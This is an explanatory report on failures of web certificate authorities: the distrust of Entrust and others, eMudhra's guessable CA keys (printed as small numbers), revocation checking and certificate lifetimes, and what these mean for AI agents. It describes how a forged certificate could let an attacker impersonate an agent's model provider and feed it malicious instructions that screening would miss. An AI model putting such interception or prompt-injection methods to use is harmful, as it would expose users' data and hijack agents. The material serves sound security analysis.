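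Entrust was probably right that the missing link endangered nobody. Medin had argued similarly for Symantec in 2017 that revocation "should be reserved for cases where there are clear security risks". Sleevi replied by asking whether Symantec thought it could ignore rules it disagreed with. Insisting on the deadline also has a practical purpose. If an intruder had issued thousands of false certificates, Entrust would have needed to revoke them within days, and its response to a harmless error suggested that it could not.

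The incident also led people to re-examine Entrust's record. In 2020, Entrust had first refused to revoke another group of faulty certificates, then promised to meet the deadlines in future. In May 2024, Mozilla judged that the new incidents had been "relatively minor initially" but that Entrust's poor response had made them much worse.

Google acted against Entrust on 27 June, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2024). In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024), Entrust's chief executive called the later errors "non-security related". But he admitted that the company had given customers extensions the rules did not allow, and that it could have helped to prevent the incidents by fully keeping its earlier promises.

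Mozilla followed on 31 July. Wilson (2024) explains in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new commitments did not differ meaningfully from those it had made in 2020 and broken.

### How distrust by date works

Each browser maker set a cut-off date and rejected only Entrust certificates issued after it, so browsers still accepted the certificates that Entrust's customers were already using. Google first chose 31 October 2024, then moved the date to 11 November to fit a Chrome release. Mozilla chose 30 November. Apple's date was 15 November, according to DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust. One participant in Mozilla's public discussion objected that such differences could mislead a website owner who tested a certificate in only one browser.

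*The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* (Ayer, 2024) explains why a cut-off date eventually removes the CA completely. Certificates could last at most 398 days at the time, so any that Entrust issued by 30 November 2024 would expire by 2 January 2026. Mozilla could then delete Entrust's root keys from its list without breaking any websites.

With a cut-off date, most owners can buy their next certificate from another CA when the old one expires. Sudden removal would force them all to replace working certificates at the same time, as many Dutch agencies had to do in 2011. But a cut-off date makes sense only if the existing certificates are probably genuine. It would not have stopped DigiNotar's false certificates, which were already in circulation.

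The method also depends on knowing when the CA issued a certificate. The CA itself writes the certificate's start date, so a dishonest CA could issue a certificate in December and date it 29 November. A browser that checked only the start date would accept it. Mozilla threatens to fully distrust any CA it catches doing this. Ayer considered the threat nearly meaningless in 2024, because Firefox did not yet require logging and the CA could keep the certificate out of the logs.

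Chrome instead uses the signed timestamps that logs issue for a certificate. The CA cannot forge these without a log's private key, so a certificate it first submits in December will carry December timestamps, whatever start date the CA gives it. But Chrome goes by the earliest timestamp, so a CA could evade the cut-off if the operator of just one accepted log agreed to backdate a timestamp.

Ayer suggests a simpler test for Firefox: reject Entrust certificates that expire after 2 January 2026. A CA would then gain nothing by changing a certificate's start date, because every certificate it issued would stop working by that day, whether or not its start date was true.

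Cut-off dates work badly outside browsers. Many programs on Linux use copies of Mozilla's list, and the usual file format cannot store the date. Ayer found that most of these programs would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject even the old ones. An AI agent whose networking code uses such a copy could therefore trust a CA that browsers had stopped trusting months earlier.

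### The sale of Entrust's business

Before the cut-off, Entrust arranged to vet applicants and sell certificates that another CA, SSL.com, would issue. Mozilla supported this because SSL.com would be responsible for checking domains and for any incidents. On 29 January 2025, Entrust announced that it was selling its public certificate business to Sectigo (Entrust, 2025).

Sectigo bought only the customers and their contracts from Entrust. In the discussion of Rowley's *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025), Sectigo's representative said that the root keys, staff and computer systems would stay with Entrust. Rowley had asked for public progress reports like those Mozilla demanded when DigiCert took over Symantec's business, but other participants thought this unnecessary because Sectigo would issue all the certificates from its own systems. Sectigo finished moving more than half a million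 certificates in September 2025 (Sectigo, 2025).

Entrust could still issue certificates from its old roots, and Sectigo's representative saw no reason why it should not. Browsers would reject those certificates, but software that did not apply the cut-off might accept them.

### Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock

On 30 May 2025, Google announced that it would use the same method against Chunghwa Telecom, from Taiwan, and NetLock, from Hungary. From version 139, Chrome rejects their certificates if the earliest log timestamp is later than 31 July 2025. This gave their customers two months' notice, compared with more than four months for Entrust's customers.

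Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives almost the same reasons as the Entrust announcement, including a pattern of compliance failures and the companies' unkept promises to improve. It tells website owners to look for issuer names that include the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, so a government connection did not protect a CA.

### Why the threat is credible

Browser makers can punish a CA without going to court because website owners need certificates that browsers accept. If Chrome stops trusting a CA, its certificates are of little use to most website owners. Customers cannot easily exert this pressure themselves. Entrust's customers wanted more time before revocation, and Entrust gave it to them, which left visitors to their websites less protected. The browser makers acted on behalf of those visitors, who don't pay the CA.

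The evidence was also public. Ayer and Google found Symantec's certificates in logs that anyone could read, and Mozilla could compare Entrust's promises in 2024 with those on file from 2020.

Finally, websites could switch to another supplier. Certificates follow a common format, so one from Sectigo can do the job of one from Entrust. Switching away from Symantec was harder because it was large and important to old devices, and 19 months passed between Google's proposal and the final stage. If nearly every agent relied on one screening service, its customers might have to tolerate poor work for at least as long because they would have no other supplier.

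### Objections to the browser makers' power

A few private companies decide whether a certificate authority (CA) can stay in business, and no independent body hears appeals. Google's policy requires a CA to provide more value to Chrome's users than the risk of including it, which leaves a great deal to Google's judgement. In 2017 Google invited public comments on Symantec through its normal process for changes to Chrome, then skipped the final approval step and treated the matter as a "product-level decision".

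Google also had a stake in the outcome. Its plan spared a few intermediate CAs that other companies ran under Symantec's roots. According to Mozilla, only Google and Apple were still running such CAs by April 2017. The exemption was defensible because those companies ran their CAs independently and had them audited, but it would have been easier to trust if an outside party had made the decision.

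Several companies run root programs, which limits the power of any one of them. Apple does not allow Chrome's root store on iPhones, for example, so Google's decisions have no effect there. Mozilla also explains its decisions in public and lets the CA reply. But this does little to help a CA that Chrome no longer trusts, since few customers want a certificate that works only in other browsers.

### The European Union's answer in Article 45

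The European Union has restricted this power for qualified website authentication certificates, which state the legal identity of a website's owner. Only CAs supervised by an EU member state may issue them. Article 45 of the revised eIDAS regulation, adopted in 2024, requires browsers to recognise these certificates and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. It also forbids subjecting the certificates to mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation.

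Browser makers may still take precautions against particular certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. They must then notify the European Commission, the national supervisor and the CA. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificates keep their qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end its precautions. This gives CAs the outside review they otherwise lack. But browser makers may find it difficult to use these grounds against a CA like Entrust, whose main failings were missed deadlines and broken promises.

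Hundreds of security researchers objected in an open letter in November 2023, before the law was final. They feared that a government could order a CA it supervised to issue false certificates, then use them to read encrypted traffic. Because the certificates would be valid throughout the EU, people in every member country would depend on the least trustworthy government. They also warned that browsers might be unable to impose stricter checks, such as requiring these certificates to be logged. The DigiNotar case gives some support to their doubts about state supervision, since the Dutch regulator learned of the break-in only after Chrome had exposed it.

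The Commission replied that the duty concerns only the display of the owner's identity. In its view, browser makers may still decide how to encrypt connections and which keys to accept. A browser could therefore require an ordinary certificate from an authority in its own root store to secure the connection, and use the qualified certificate only to show who owns the website. A false qualified certificate could then mislead users about the owner but would not let a government read their traffic.

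The regulation's preamble supports this reading, which says the duty does not affect browser makers' freedom to protect web traffic with the technology they consider most appropriate. If the courts agree, that answers the researchers' most serious objection. A preamble helps judges interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, and the Commission's view does not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which would make the final ruling in a dispute.

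## eMudhra: certificate authority keys that anyone could guess

In October 2026, browser makers had to deal with a mistake by eMudhra, an Indian CA that sells certificates under the brand emSign. Eight of its intermediate certificates had private keys so small that a laptop could guess them in under a second, and one of the keys was the number 4. The mistake let anyone impersonate almost any website, which made it more serious than Entrust's missing web links, which endangered nobody.

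Six of the eight keys were for signing website certificates and two were for signing software publishers' certificates. eMudhra created them on 30 April 2025 and says it never used them to issue a certificate to a customer. They were still dangerous, because software that trusted eMudhra would accept a certificate signed with one of these keys no matter who had signed it.

### Why a small private key is fatal

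The keys belonged to a system called P-384, which is based on an elliptic curve. There is a rule for adding two points on the curve to get a third, and everyone who uses P-384 starts from the same published point, G. The private key is a whole number, d. The public key, which appears in the certificate, is the point that results from adding G to itself until there are d copies:

public key = d × G

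This calculation is quick even when d is enormous, because a computer can keep doubling. It adds G to itself to get 2 × G, doubles that to get 4 × G, and so on, then adds together the results it needs. For a private key of 56, those are 32 × G, 16 × G and 8 × G. A 384-bit private key takes fewer than 800 doublings and additions.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for working back from the public key to d. Helme (2026) explains in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that a proper P-384 key is a random number with about 10¹¹⁵ possible values. The best methods known for ordinary computers are much faster than trying every value, but they still need around 2¹⁹² steps, which would take about 2 × 10³⁸ years at a trillion steps a second.

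eMudhra's keys consisted of 47 bytes of zeros and one byte that varied. A byte has 256 possible values, and zero is not a valid key. An attacker could therefore calculate 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on, compare each result with the public key in the certificate, and find the private key after at most 255 attempts. Helme did this for all eight:

| What the intermediate was for | Private key, series G3B | Private key, series G3C |
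|---|---|---|
| Websites, checking only the domain | 156 | 230 |
| Websites, also checking the organisation | 155 | 4 |
| Websites, with the strictest identity check | 115 | 56 |
| Software publishers | 66 | 237 |

Software that checks the format of these certificates finds nothing wrong, because the point 4 × G is as valid as any other point on the curve. The weakness shows up only if someone tries small numbers as the private key.

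With one of the six website keys, an attacker could sign a certificate for a bank, an email service or the company that runs an agent's language model. The attacker would still have to divert the victim's connection, as the attacker in Iran did in 2011. But an attacker could calculate eMudhra's keys from public files, whereas DigiNotar's intruder first had to break into a guarded network.

Sectigo had unintentionally widened the danger in May 2025, when it used one of its own roots, AAA Certificate Services, to issue a second certificate for each of the eight keys. This practice, called cross-signing, lets a CA's certificates work in software that trusts only another CA's root. As a result, software could accept a forged certificate even if its root store didn't include eMudhra.

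### From the first report to the removal of eMudhra's roots

A researcher known as Wayne reported the keys on 17 October 2026. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public page about the case, Wayne used each of the eight private keys to sign the message "We have a problem here". Only someone who had the keys could have made those signatures, so the browser makers could confirm the problem without waiting for eMudhra to investigate.

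| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Google and Mozilla receive the report and block the eight intermediates in Chrome and Firefox |
| 18 October | eMudhra revokes the eight intermediates |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them, and operators of other root stores receive a private warning |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them, and Google and Mozilla make the problem public |
| 22 October | eMudhra's board decides to leave the global website certificate business |
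| 7 November | eMudhra revokes eight more intermediates |
| 10 November | eMudhra files its full incident report |
| 16 November | Last day on which Chrome and Firefox accept new certificates under eMudhra's G1 root; Microsoft starts removing the ten eMudhra roots it still trusts |

Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome blocked the keys themselves, so the block also covered Sectigo's versions of the certificates. The researcher told both browser makers and eMudhra at the same time, so eMudhra had no opportunity to keep quiet the way DigiNotar did.

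eMudhra (2026) described its decision to leave the business as voluntary. It had some choice, since browsers still trusted its older root, G1, and Mozilla had said it was not removing that root for now. But Mozilla had already removed the root behind the eight weak intermediates from its list, Chrome was about to do the same, and the company's shares had fallen by 20%.

Google soon announced that Chrome would stop trusting G1. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra, when questioned about how it handled keys, had not shown that the risk was limited to the eight. Google did not claim that anyone had compromised G1. As with Symantec, it expected the CA to prove that its other certificates were safe.

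Google used the cut-off method it had developed for Entrust, so Chrome still accepts G1 certificates logged by 16 November. Microsoft (2026) instead withdrew trust from every certificate under eMudhra's remaining roots. A website with an older G1 certificate could therefore work in Chrome but fail in Microsoft's Edge.

Some of eMudhra's customers probably had to switch twice. By 28 October, a group of US customers with about 30,800 certificates under the discredited root had switched to G1, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026). On 10 November InCommon, which supplies certificates to US universities, announced that its G1 service was "no longer viable for public trust". InCommon switched to another CA, SSL.com, and asked universities to replace the affected certificates by the end of 16 November. eMudhra did not name the US customers that had switched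 to G1, but InCommon appears to be one of them.

India's IT ministry set up a team to investigate and said that the country's digital signature services were unaffected, according to The New Indian Express' *Government sets up special team to probe eMudhra security incident* (2026). However, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra: Private key compromise of Intermediate Certificates* (2026), the main public ticket on the case, is linked to complaints that Firefox would no longer open two Indian government websites.

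### How the keys got past eMudhra's checks

A CA creates its important keys in a key ceremony, a formal procedure in which staff follow a script. The keys are supposed to stay inside a hardware security module (HSM), a device that generates and protects private keys. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an early comment, apparently from an eMudhra employee, that the script used that day seemed to have a flaw.

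eMudhra later gave more detail, which Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) summarises. The script was meant to generate strong random keys and did so, but an error made it produce a second, weak set as well. The two sets had similar labels, and staff used the weak one when they requested the certificates.

The incident report of 10 November addresses why eMudhra's keys were outside an HSM in the first place. eMudhra made 16 keys in the same ceremony, the eight weak ones and eight of another type, RSA. When staff imported them into the HSM, the private keys passed through the memory of a Python program on an ordinary computer. Anyone who controlled that computer at the time could have copied them.

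eMudhra revoked all eight intermediates with RSA keys because it could not show that it had followed its own published rules for moving keys. The keys were not weak, and four of the intermediates had been issuing certificates to customers since May. eMudhra gave "cessation of operation" as the reason, although it had revoked the first eight for key compromise. Someone asked on Mozilla's ticket why it had not given key compromise as the reason again, and eMudhra had not replied by 14 November.

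It is unclear whether an outside auditor witnessed the ceremony. A witness might have objected to the Python program but would have had little chance of spotting the weak keys, because witnesses can only confirm that staff followed the script, and the script itself was flawed. At least one annual audit should have come due between April 2025 and October 2026. If an auditor examined these intermediates, they did not try the first 255 numbers as keys.

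eMudhra's own review took longer than planned and still missed the problem. In 2025 the company reported that it had disclosed 24 new intermediate certificates late, by its own count two days after the deadline. It had generated them on 30 April, the date of the ceremony, so they almost certainly included the eight weak ones. According to Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra: Delayed Publication of Issuing CA Certificates In CCADB* (2025), a second member of staff had needed extra time to check the certificates thoroughly against the rules. A reviewer on the ticket called the delay "relatively minor" but criticised eMudhra for repeatedly ignoring the instructions for incident reports and for failing to prevent a repeat of a similar incident.

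eMudhra has appointed the accounting firm KPMG to review the case, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). KPMG is independent of eMudhra, but eMudhra chose it. Outsiders will be able to judge its work only if eMudhra or KPMG publishes the findings.

### The wrongly signed revocation lists of 2025

A more specific warning had come on 29 May 2025, a month after the ceremony, when eMudhra published lists of revoked certificates for the six website intermediates. A CA signs each list with the intermediate's private key, so anyone can check the signature against the public key in the intermediate's certificate. The signatures on all six lists failed this check.

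Sectigo noticed the invalid signatures and emailed eMudhra on 3 June, but eMudhra's mail filter quarantined the message. A second email got through on 5 June, and eMudhra published corrected lists the next morning. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra: Invalid CRL signatures* (2025), the company blamed a manual process in which staff had selected the wrong key. It promised to automate this and check every signature before publication. The ticket was closed in July after a final call for comments, and nobody had asked what the wrong keys were or why eMudhra had them.

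eMudhra's later account suggests an answer. If the ceremony produced two sets of keys with similar labels, staff may have signed the first lists with the strong set, which did not match the certificates. This is an inference, and the wrong keys could have come from somewhere else. The corrected lists are easier to explain. Their signatures had to match the public keys in the certificates, so eMudhra must have signed them with the weak private keys. In fixing the lists, it started using numbers like 4 and 56 as signing keys.

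The invalid signature showed that eMudhra had lost track of which key belonged to which certificate. The reviewers had a plausible explanation for it, no customers were at risk, and nobody could tell the size of a key from an invalid signature. But if someone had asked eMudhra to account for every key from the April ceremony, the company would probably have found the second set. The promised signature checks could not have helped, because a signature made with a weak key is still valid.

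### Browsers were protected and much other software was not

The public logs were designed only to detect this kind of attack, but Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari also reject website certificates that are missing from them. The logs contained no certificates from the six website intermediates, so a forged one would not have worked in these browsers by default, even before anyone knew about the weak keys.

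Most other software had no such protection. Helme lists curl (a common tool for downloading files), git, package managers, and programs written in Python, Node.js, Go or Java. By default, these usually trust a list of CAs stored on the computer and check neither the logs nor whether a CA has revoked a certificate. eMudhra's revocation on 18 October therefore did nothing for them, and each needed a software update:

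| Software | Versions with the fix |
|---|---|
| Go | 1.26.10 and 1.27.3 |
| Node.js | 22.23.4, 24.22.1 and 26.12.1 |
| certifi, a list of CAs for Python programs | 2026.10.19 |
| pip and uv, which install Python packages | 26.2.2 and 0.13.4 |
| List of CAs for curl | 2026-10-20 |
| Debian Linux, list of CAs | 20250419~deb12u2, 20250419+deb13u1 and 20260816+nmu1 |
| Ubuntu Linux 24.04, list of CAs | 20260816ubuntu0.24.04.1 |
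| Fedora Linux, list of CAs | 2026.2.92_v9.0.319 |
| Alpine Linux, list of CAs | 20261020-r0 |
| Command-line tools in macOS | 15.8.3, 26.7.3 and 27.2.1 |

Protection could differ between programs on the same computer. Apple blocked the intermediates in Safari on 19 October, but did not fix the copies of curl, git and Python that come with macOS until 9 November. For three weeks, a Mac user could have used curl to download a program from a forged website without getting the warning that Safari would have shown for the same site.

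Many programs have no way to block a single intermediate, so Jackson advised their maintainers to consider removing the whole root. Mozilla removed it from the list that other software copies, and warned that some genuine websites would stop working in that software until they changed their certificates. Because of Sectigo's cross-signing, a program that had dropped eMudhra's root could still accept a forged certificate through Sectigo's root. The public page on the case therefore provides separate test websites for the two routes.

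Maintainers had little time to respond. The operators of other root stores learned of the problem on 19 October. Mozilla's announcement the next day did not explain what was wrong with the keys, but it included the affected certificates, so anyone could find the flaw by trying small numbers. A participant in Mozilla's discussion soon pointed out that the keys were a single byte long, and Helme published all eight keys that evening. Fixes for the FreeBSD operating system and for Bun, an alternative to Node.js, were still pending when the public page listed them.

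### What the gap means for AI agents

AI agents commonly run on the software in the second group. OpenClaw runs on Node.js, LiteLLM is a Python library, and coding agents routinely use git and curl. Many agents would therefore probably have accepted a forged eMudhra certificate until their operators installed the updates. This is an inference, because there seems to be no published test of how the main agent frameworks check certificates. Some operators may also have added stricter checks.

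An agent that opens a page in Chrome gets Chrome's protection for that page, but its other connections may go through Node.js or Python. Electron, which many desktop applications use to run Chrome's underlying engine, also needed a fix, so using that engine doesn't guarantee the same protection.

The agent's connection to its language model may be the most valuable one to attack. Someone who impersonated the model's provider could read everything the agent sent to the model, including its access key, and could reply with malicious instructions. The agent would treat these as the model's decisions, so a service that screens web pages for planted instructions would not catch them.

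Agents often run in containers, which are packaged copies of a program and everything it needs. A container built before 19 October keeps its old list of CAs until someone rebuilds it, even if the computer it runs on is up to date. Pinning and cooldowns, which helped against the altered Trivy, could also have delayed the fix. A three-day cooldown on certifi, for example, would have blocked it until 22 October, two days after Helme published the keys.

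An operator can check whether an agent is still exposed by having it connect to the test websites from inside its container, with the same networking code it uses for its work. A certificate error means the agent is safe from these particular keys.

### Why nobody can rule out misuse

No one is known to have misused the keys. eMudhra found no sign of it, and CERT-In, India's national computer emergency team, said public disclosures had not confirmed any attacks as of 21 October. No forged certificates appeared in the logs, which is good evidence that none were used against browsers, because browsers would have accepted only a logged certificate.

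For other software, the lack of known cases means much less. Stealing a key from a CA may leave traces on its servers, but here an attacker could have calculated the key from a public certificate on their own computer. eMudhra's finding that nobody had broken into its systems therefore doesn't show whether anyone had the keys. The certificates had been in a public database since 10 May 2025, which gave attackers about 17 months before Wayne's report.

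A forged certificate would also have left few traces when used. The attacker needed to show it only to the victim, and programs like curl do not normally keep the certificates they receive. Recordings of network traffic would often not reveal it either, because TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's encryption protocol, encrypts the certificate.

Investigators could estimate the number of DigiNotar's victims because many browsers had queried its status service about the false certificate. Software that never checks for revocation sends no such queries, so skipping the check both left these programs exposed and removed the best evidence of an attack.

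## What software does when a check is withdrawn or cannot be reached

Most of the software exposed to eMudhra's weak keys never checks whether a certificate authority (CA) has revoked a certificate. Browsers used to check by querying the CA but have largely stopped. Their reasons are relevant to agents, which must also decide whether to proceed when a scanner, screening service or identity service does not respond.

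### How browsers asked about a certificate

Browsers used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether a website's certificate had been revoked. The certificate contained the address of a status service run by the certificate authority (CA). The browser sent this service the certificate's serial number and got back a signed reply giving its status as good, revoked or unknown. The reply was valid for a few days, so the browser could store it and skip the check on visits during that time.

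If no reply came, browsers generally loaded the page anyway, which engineers call "soft-fail". One reason was that hotel Wi-Fi networks often make guests sign in on a secure page while blocking all other connections, including the one to the CA, so a browser that required a reply could not have loaded the sign-in page. If every browser had required a reply, an attacker could also have made many websites unreachable by flooding one CA's status service.

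In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012), Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome at Google, compared browsers' revocation checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". He explained that a stolen certificate is useful only to someone who can intercept the victim's connection to the website. Such an attacker, for example the operator of a fake Wi-Fi hotspot or a government that controls the cables, can usually also block the browser's query to the certificate authority. The browser then gets no reply and accepts the revoked certificate.

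Some attackers can redirect a website's traffic but not the victim's queries to the CA. Langley argued in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) that the check fails against these attackers too. They can save a "good" reply from before the revocation and present it with the revoked certificate until the reply expires. If they control the website's domain, they can also get new certificates from one CA after another, much as the country-domain hijackers did in September 2026.

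A check that fails open achieves little, as an invented example shows. Suppose attackers with revoked certificates intercept 100 of 10 million connections, and the status service fails to answer 1% of ordinary queries. The attackers block the check every time, so software that fails open stops none of them. Software that fails closed stops all 100, along with about 100,000 harmless connections. About one in 1,000 missing answers is due to an attack, compared with one in 100,000 connections overall.

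The checks were also slow. Langley reported that a successful check typically took about 0.3 seconds, with an average of nearly a second. The checks also revealed to the CA which internet address was visiting which website. This information helped DigiNotar's investigators, but CAs were collecting it about everyone else too.

### When waiting for a verifier stops everything

During an outage in 2020, applications on Apple's Macs hung or took minutes to open because an Apple server was responding very slowly. When a user opened an application, the Mac could contact this server to check the developer's certificate. Apple had designed the check to fail open, so a Mac that was offline skipped it. But the software did not treat a slow response as a failure, so it kept waiting. Users could solve the problem by disconnecting from the internet.

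The security company CrowdStrike caused a much larger outage in 2024. Its software runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, and a faulty update to its detection rules crashed computers around the world. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled flights, and Delta later sued CrowdStrike.

A fail-open setting would not have helped CrowdStrike's customers, because the verifier crashed the computer it was running on. A scanning plug-in inside an agent could crash the agent in the same way.

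### Lists sent to the browser in advance

Google instead sent Chrome a list of important revocations, called a CRLSet, through its normal update system. The browser can check this list without contacting anyone, which avoids the delay and keeps the user's visits private. An attacker can still block updates, but must do so continuously from the moment of the revocation, whereas an OCSP query has to be blocked only during the attack. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* adds that the list protects users only if the CA revoked the certificate before their last download.

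The CRLSet leaves out most revocations to save space. Langley had hoped that CAs would separate urgent revocations from administrative ones, such as those made when a website changes its certificate, but he wrote in 2014 that this mostly had not happened. He estimated that handling far more revocations would require about 100 times as much data.

Mozilla uses two systems. OneCRL lists revoked intermediate certificates, which are few but dangerous. CRLite compresses the revocations of website certificates into a file small enough to send to every copy of Firefox, so Mozilla largely avoids having to choose which revocations to include. However, the file is only as current as its last update, and programs such as curl do not receive it. Chrome and Firefox could block eMudhra's intermediates within hours because their makers can send out such changes without users having to act.

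With these lists in place, CAs began to close their status services. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* made OCSP optional from March 2024 and required CAs to publish revocation lists instead. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) explains that Let's Encrypt switched off its service on 6 August 2025, mainly because of the privacy risk. Google's CA delayed its deadline to 1 May 2026 for customers who needed more time (Google Trust Services, *OCSP Support Update*, 2025).

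Let's Encrypt also ended support for OCSP Must-Staple, a stricter version that Langley had considered promising. The website fetched a recent reply and presented it with its certificate, and the browser was supposed to reject the certificate if the reply was missing. The CA no longer saw the visitor, and an attacker gained nothing by blocking a query. But a website that failed to get a fresh reply in time would lock out its own visitors.

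Danny McPherson of Verisign, which runs the .com registry, thinks the industry should have improved OCSP instead. In *Why OCSP Now?*, a post on CircleID, he warns of "stale trust" (relying on old evidence about a certificate) and argues that the browsers' decision has harmed other uses of certificates. The post is part of a series promoting Verisign's own ideas about status checking, but he has a point about software outside browsers, which lost the status service and often has no pushed list to replace it.

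### Shorter certificate lifetimes

A missed revocation does less harm if the certificate expires soon. The CA/Browser Forum has therefore agreed to shorten certificate lifetimes in stages. It is also reducing how long a CA may reuse an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
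| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

If a thief steals a website's key on a random day in its certificate's life, the certificate will work for another 199 days on average under the old 398-day maximum, but only about 24 under a 47-day maximum. Shorter lifetimes protect every program that checks expiry dates, including those that never check for revocation, and an attacker cannot block this protection. The limit on reusing old domain checks also means that someone who hijacks a domain can reuse a successful check for at most ten days.

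In return, a website has to renew at least eight times a year, which is hardly practical without automation. It also becomes more dependent on its CA, which could cut it off within 47 days by refusing to renew, without revoking anything. Short lifetimes also do little against a stolen CA key, since the thief can keep signing new certificates.

Twenty-four days is still a long time for a thief to use a stolen key, so CAs have to be able to withdraw certificates. In 2026, two CAs withdrew large numbers of them even though nobody had stolen any keys.

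### HARICA's two forced replacements

HARICA is a Greek CA that supplies many European universities. To follow a Chrome rule, it promised in its policy document that from 15 June 2026 its website certificates would no longer include a marking that lets them also identify a computer connecting to a server. Google then postponed the rule to March 2027, but HARICA forgot to change the document. According to its incident report (HARICA, 2026), the 66,105 certificates it issued in the month after 15 June therefore violated its own policy, although they complied with Chrome's rules.

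An outsider reported the mismatch on 15 July. The Forum's rules give a CA five days to revoke certificates that violate its own policy, according to CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026). HARICA arranged replacements, then revoked 63,525 certificates in 17 minutes on 20 July.

While reviewing this incident, Chrome's team found another mismatch. HARICA had stopped putting an OCSP address in its certificates in March, as other CAs were doing, but its policy still required one. HARICA corrected the policy on 21 July but still had to revoke about 235,000 certificates by 25 July, including those that customers had replaced the week before.

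The replacement overloaded HARICA's systems. In a letter to its academic customers, HARICA (2026) partly blamed people who replaced certificates by hand although it had promised to handle this, and programs that ignored its schedule for spreading out the requests. The University of Freiburg's *Problems issuing certificates via HARICA* (2026) reported repeated timeouts. Munich's university of applied sciences, HM (2026), hastily connected its certificate portal to Let's Encrypt instead. By the afternoon of 23 July, about 71% of the affected domain names had new certificates. HARICA could not automatically replace about 1,500 certificates.

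The known harm was mostly extra work and a few anxious days for administrators. But the second revocation had almost no direct security benefit, because the certificates were, in HARICA's words, "fully trustworthy" and the error was in a document it had already corrected. Chrome's team replied that both incidents were entirely avoidable and that CAs should automatically compare their certificates with their policies instead of asking for weaker rules, and HARICA agreed.

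A longer deadline for harmless errors would have spared the universities some trouble, but the objections in Entrust's case apply here too. A CA benefits from calling its errors harmless, and it needs practice for an emergency. SSL.com handled a harder case in April 2026, revoking 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours, according to Wayne (2026) in *EJBCA*.

CAs do not always revoke certificates on time. DigiCert (2024) reports that a customer obtained a court order against a revocation in July 2024. Because of the order and its own concerns about critical infrastructure, DigiCert delayed the revocation for all affected customers by up to five days. A relying party therefore cannot assume that a verifier will be free to withdraw a bad verdict on time.

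### GlobalSign and the Russian banks

GlobalSign, a Japanese-owned certificate authority registered in Belgium, began to revoke the certificates of Russian companies under sanctions on 13 June 2026. IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) found GlobalSign certificates on 13.4% of the .ru websites it examined, compared with about 1% of websites worldwide.

GlobalSign's Russian office said that new CA/Browser Forum rules had made sanctions checks compulsory from 4 May. ServerNews' *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у российских компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026) cites the website OpenNet, which disputes this and dates the requirement to 2022. OpenNet suggests that GlobalSign had relied on a legal exception for services that protect the internet, until its lawyers or a regulator decided it did not apply.

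Early reports said 15,000 to 20,000 domains were at risk. Later counts are of certificates, and one organisation can have many. Antipov (2026), in *HTTPS с геополитическим привкусом. Российским сайтам снова показывают красную карточку*, reports that nine foreign CAs revoked 7,136 certificates belonging to 620 Russian organisations between 5 June and 15 September. GlobalSign revoked 4,787 of them. Sanctions may not explain the whole total, because some of HARICA's mass revocations in Russia took place on 20 and 25 July, when it was also revoking certificates that broke its own policy.

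Some Russian websites stopped loading in Chrome, Safari and Edge, according to Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026). Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) reports that the major banks responded by moving from GlobalSign to HARICA, which at first refused to revoke their certificates because it did not consider itself "the competent authority" on the legal question. After the Greek supervisor became involved, the banks moved to TrustAsia, a Chinese certificate authority. By early August, seven of them were using certificates from Russia's Ministry of Digital Development.

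No major browser trusts the ministry's root, so the ministry asks people to install it themselves. Whoever controls an installed root can sign a certificate for any website, including Gmail. The Russian state also has equipment inside the country's networks that could redirect traffic. In June, IPinfo had found the ministry's certificates on only 17 websites. The revocations pushed bank customers towards a CA that could help the government read their messages, although the old certificates had no security problems.

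Since 2023, CAs have had to record a reason for each new revocation, so software could in theory treat such withdrawals differently from the theft of a key. But the CA chooses the reason. eMudhra gave "cessation of operation" for intermediate certificates whose keys had passed through an ordinary computer, so an agent that ignored every revocation not marked "key compromise" would have kept trusting those certificates.

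### Choosing a rule for three tasks

The travel agent from the first example has to read a fare page, install a skill for comparing fares, and pay for the flight. If a check at any of these steps returns a bad result, such as a revoked certificate or a "malicious" label, the agent should stop and tell the user. The rules below apply when a check returns no answer. Their time limits are judgements, since no standard sets them.

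| Task | If no answer comes | Oldest stored verdict to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a page | Continue, but only read | Revocation list: 7 days. Screening result: any age, for identical text |
| Installing a skill | Stop | 24 hours, for identical files |
| Sending a payment | Stop and ask the user | Revocation list: 24 hours. Verdict on the payee: 5 minutes |

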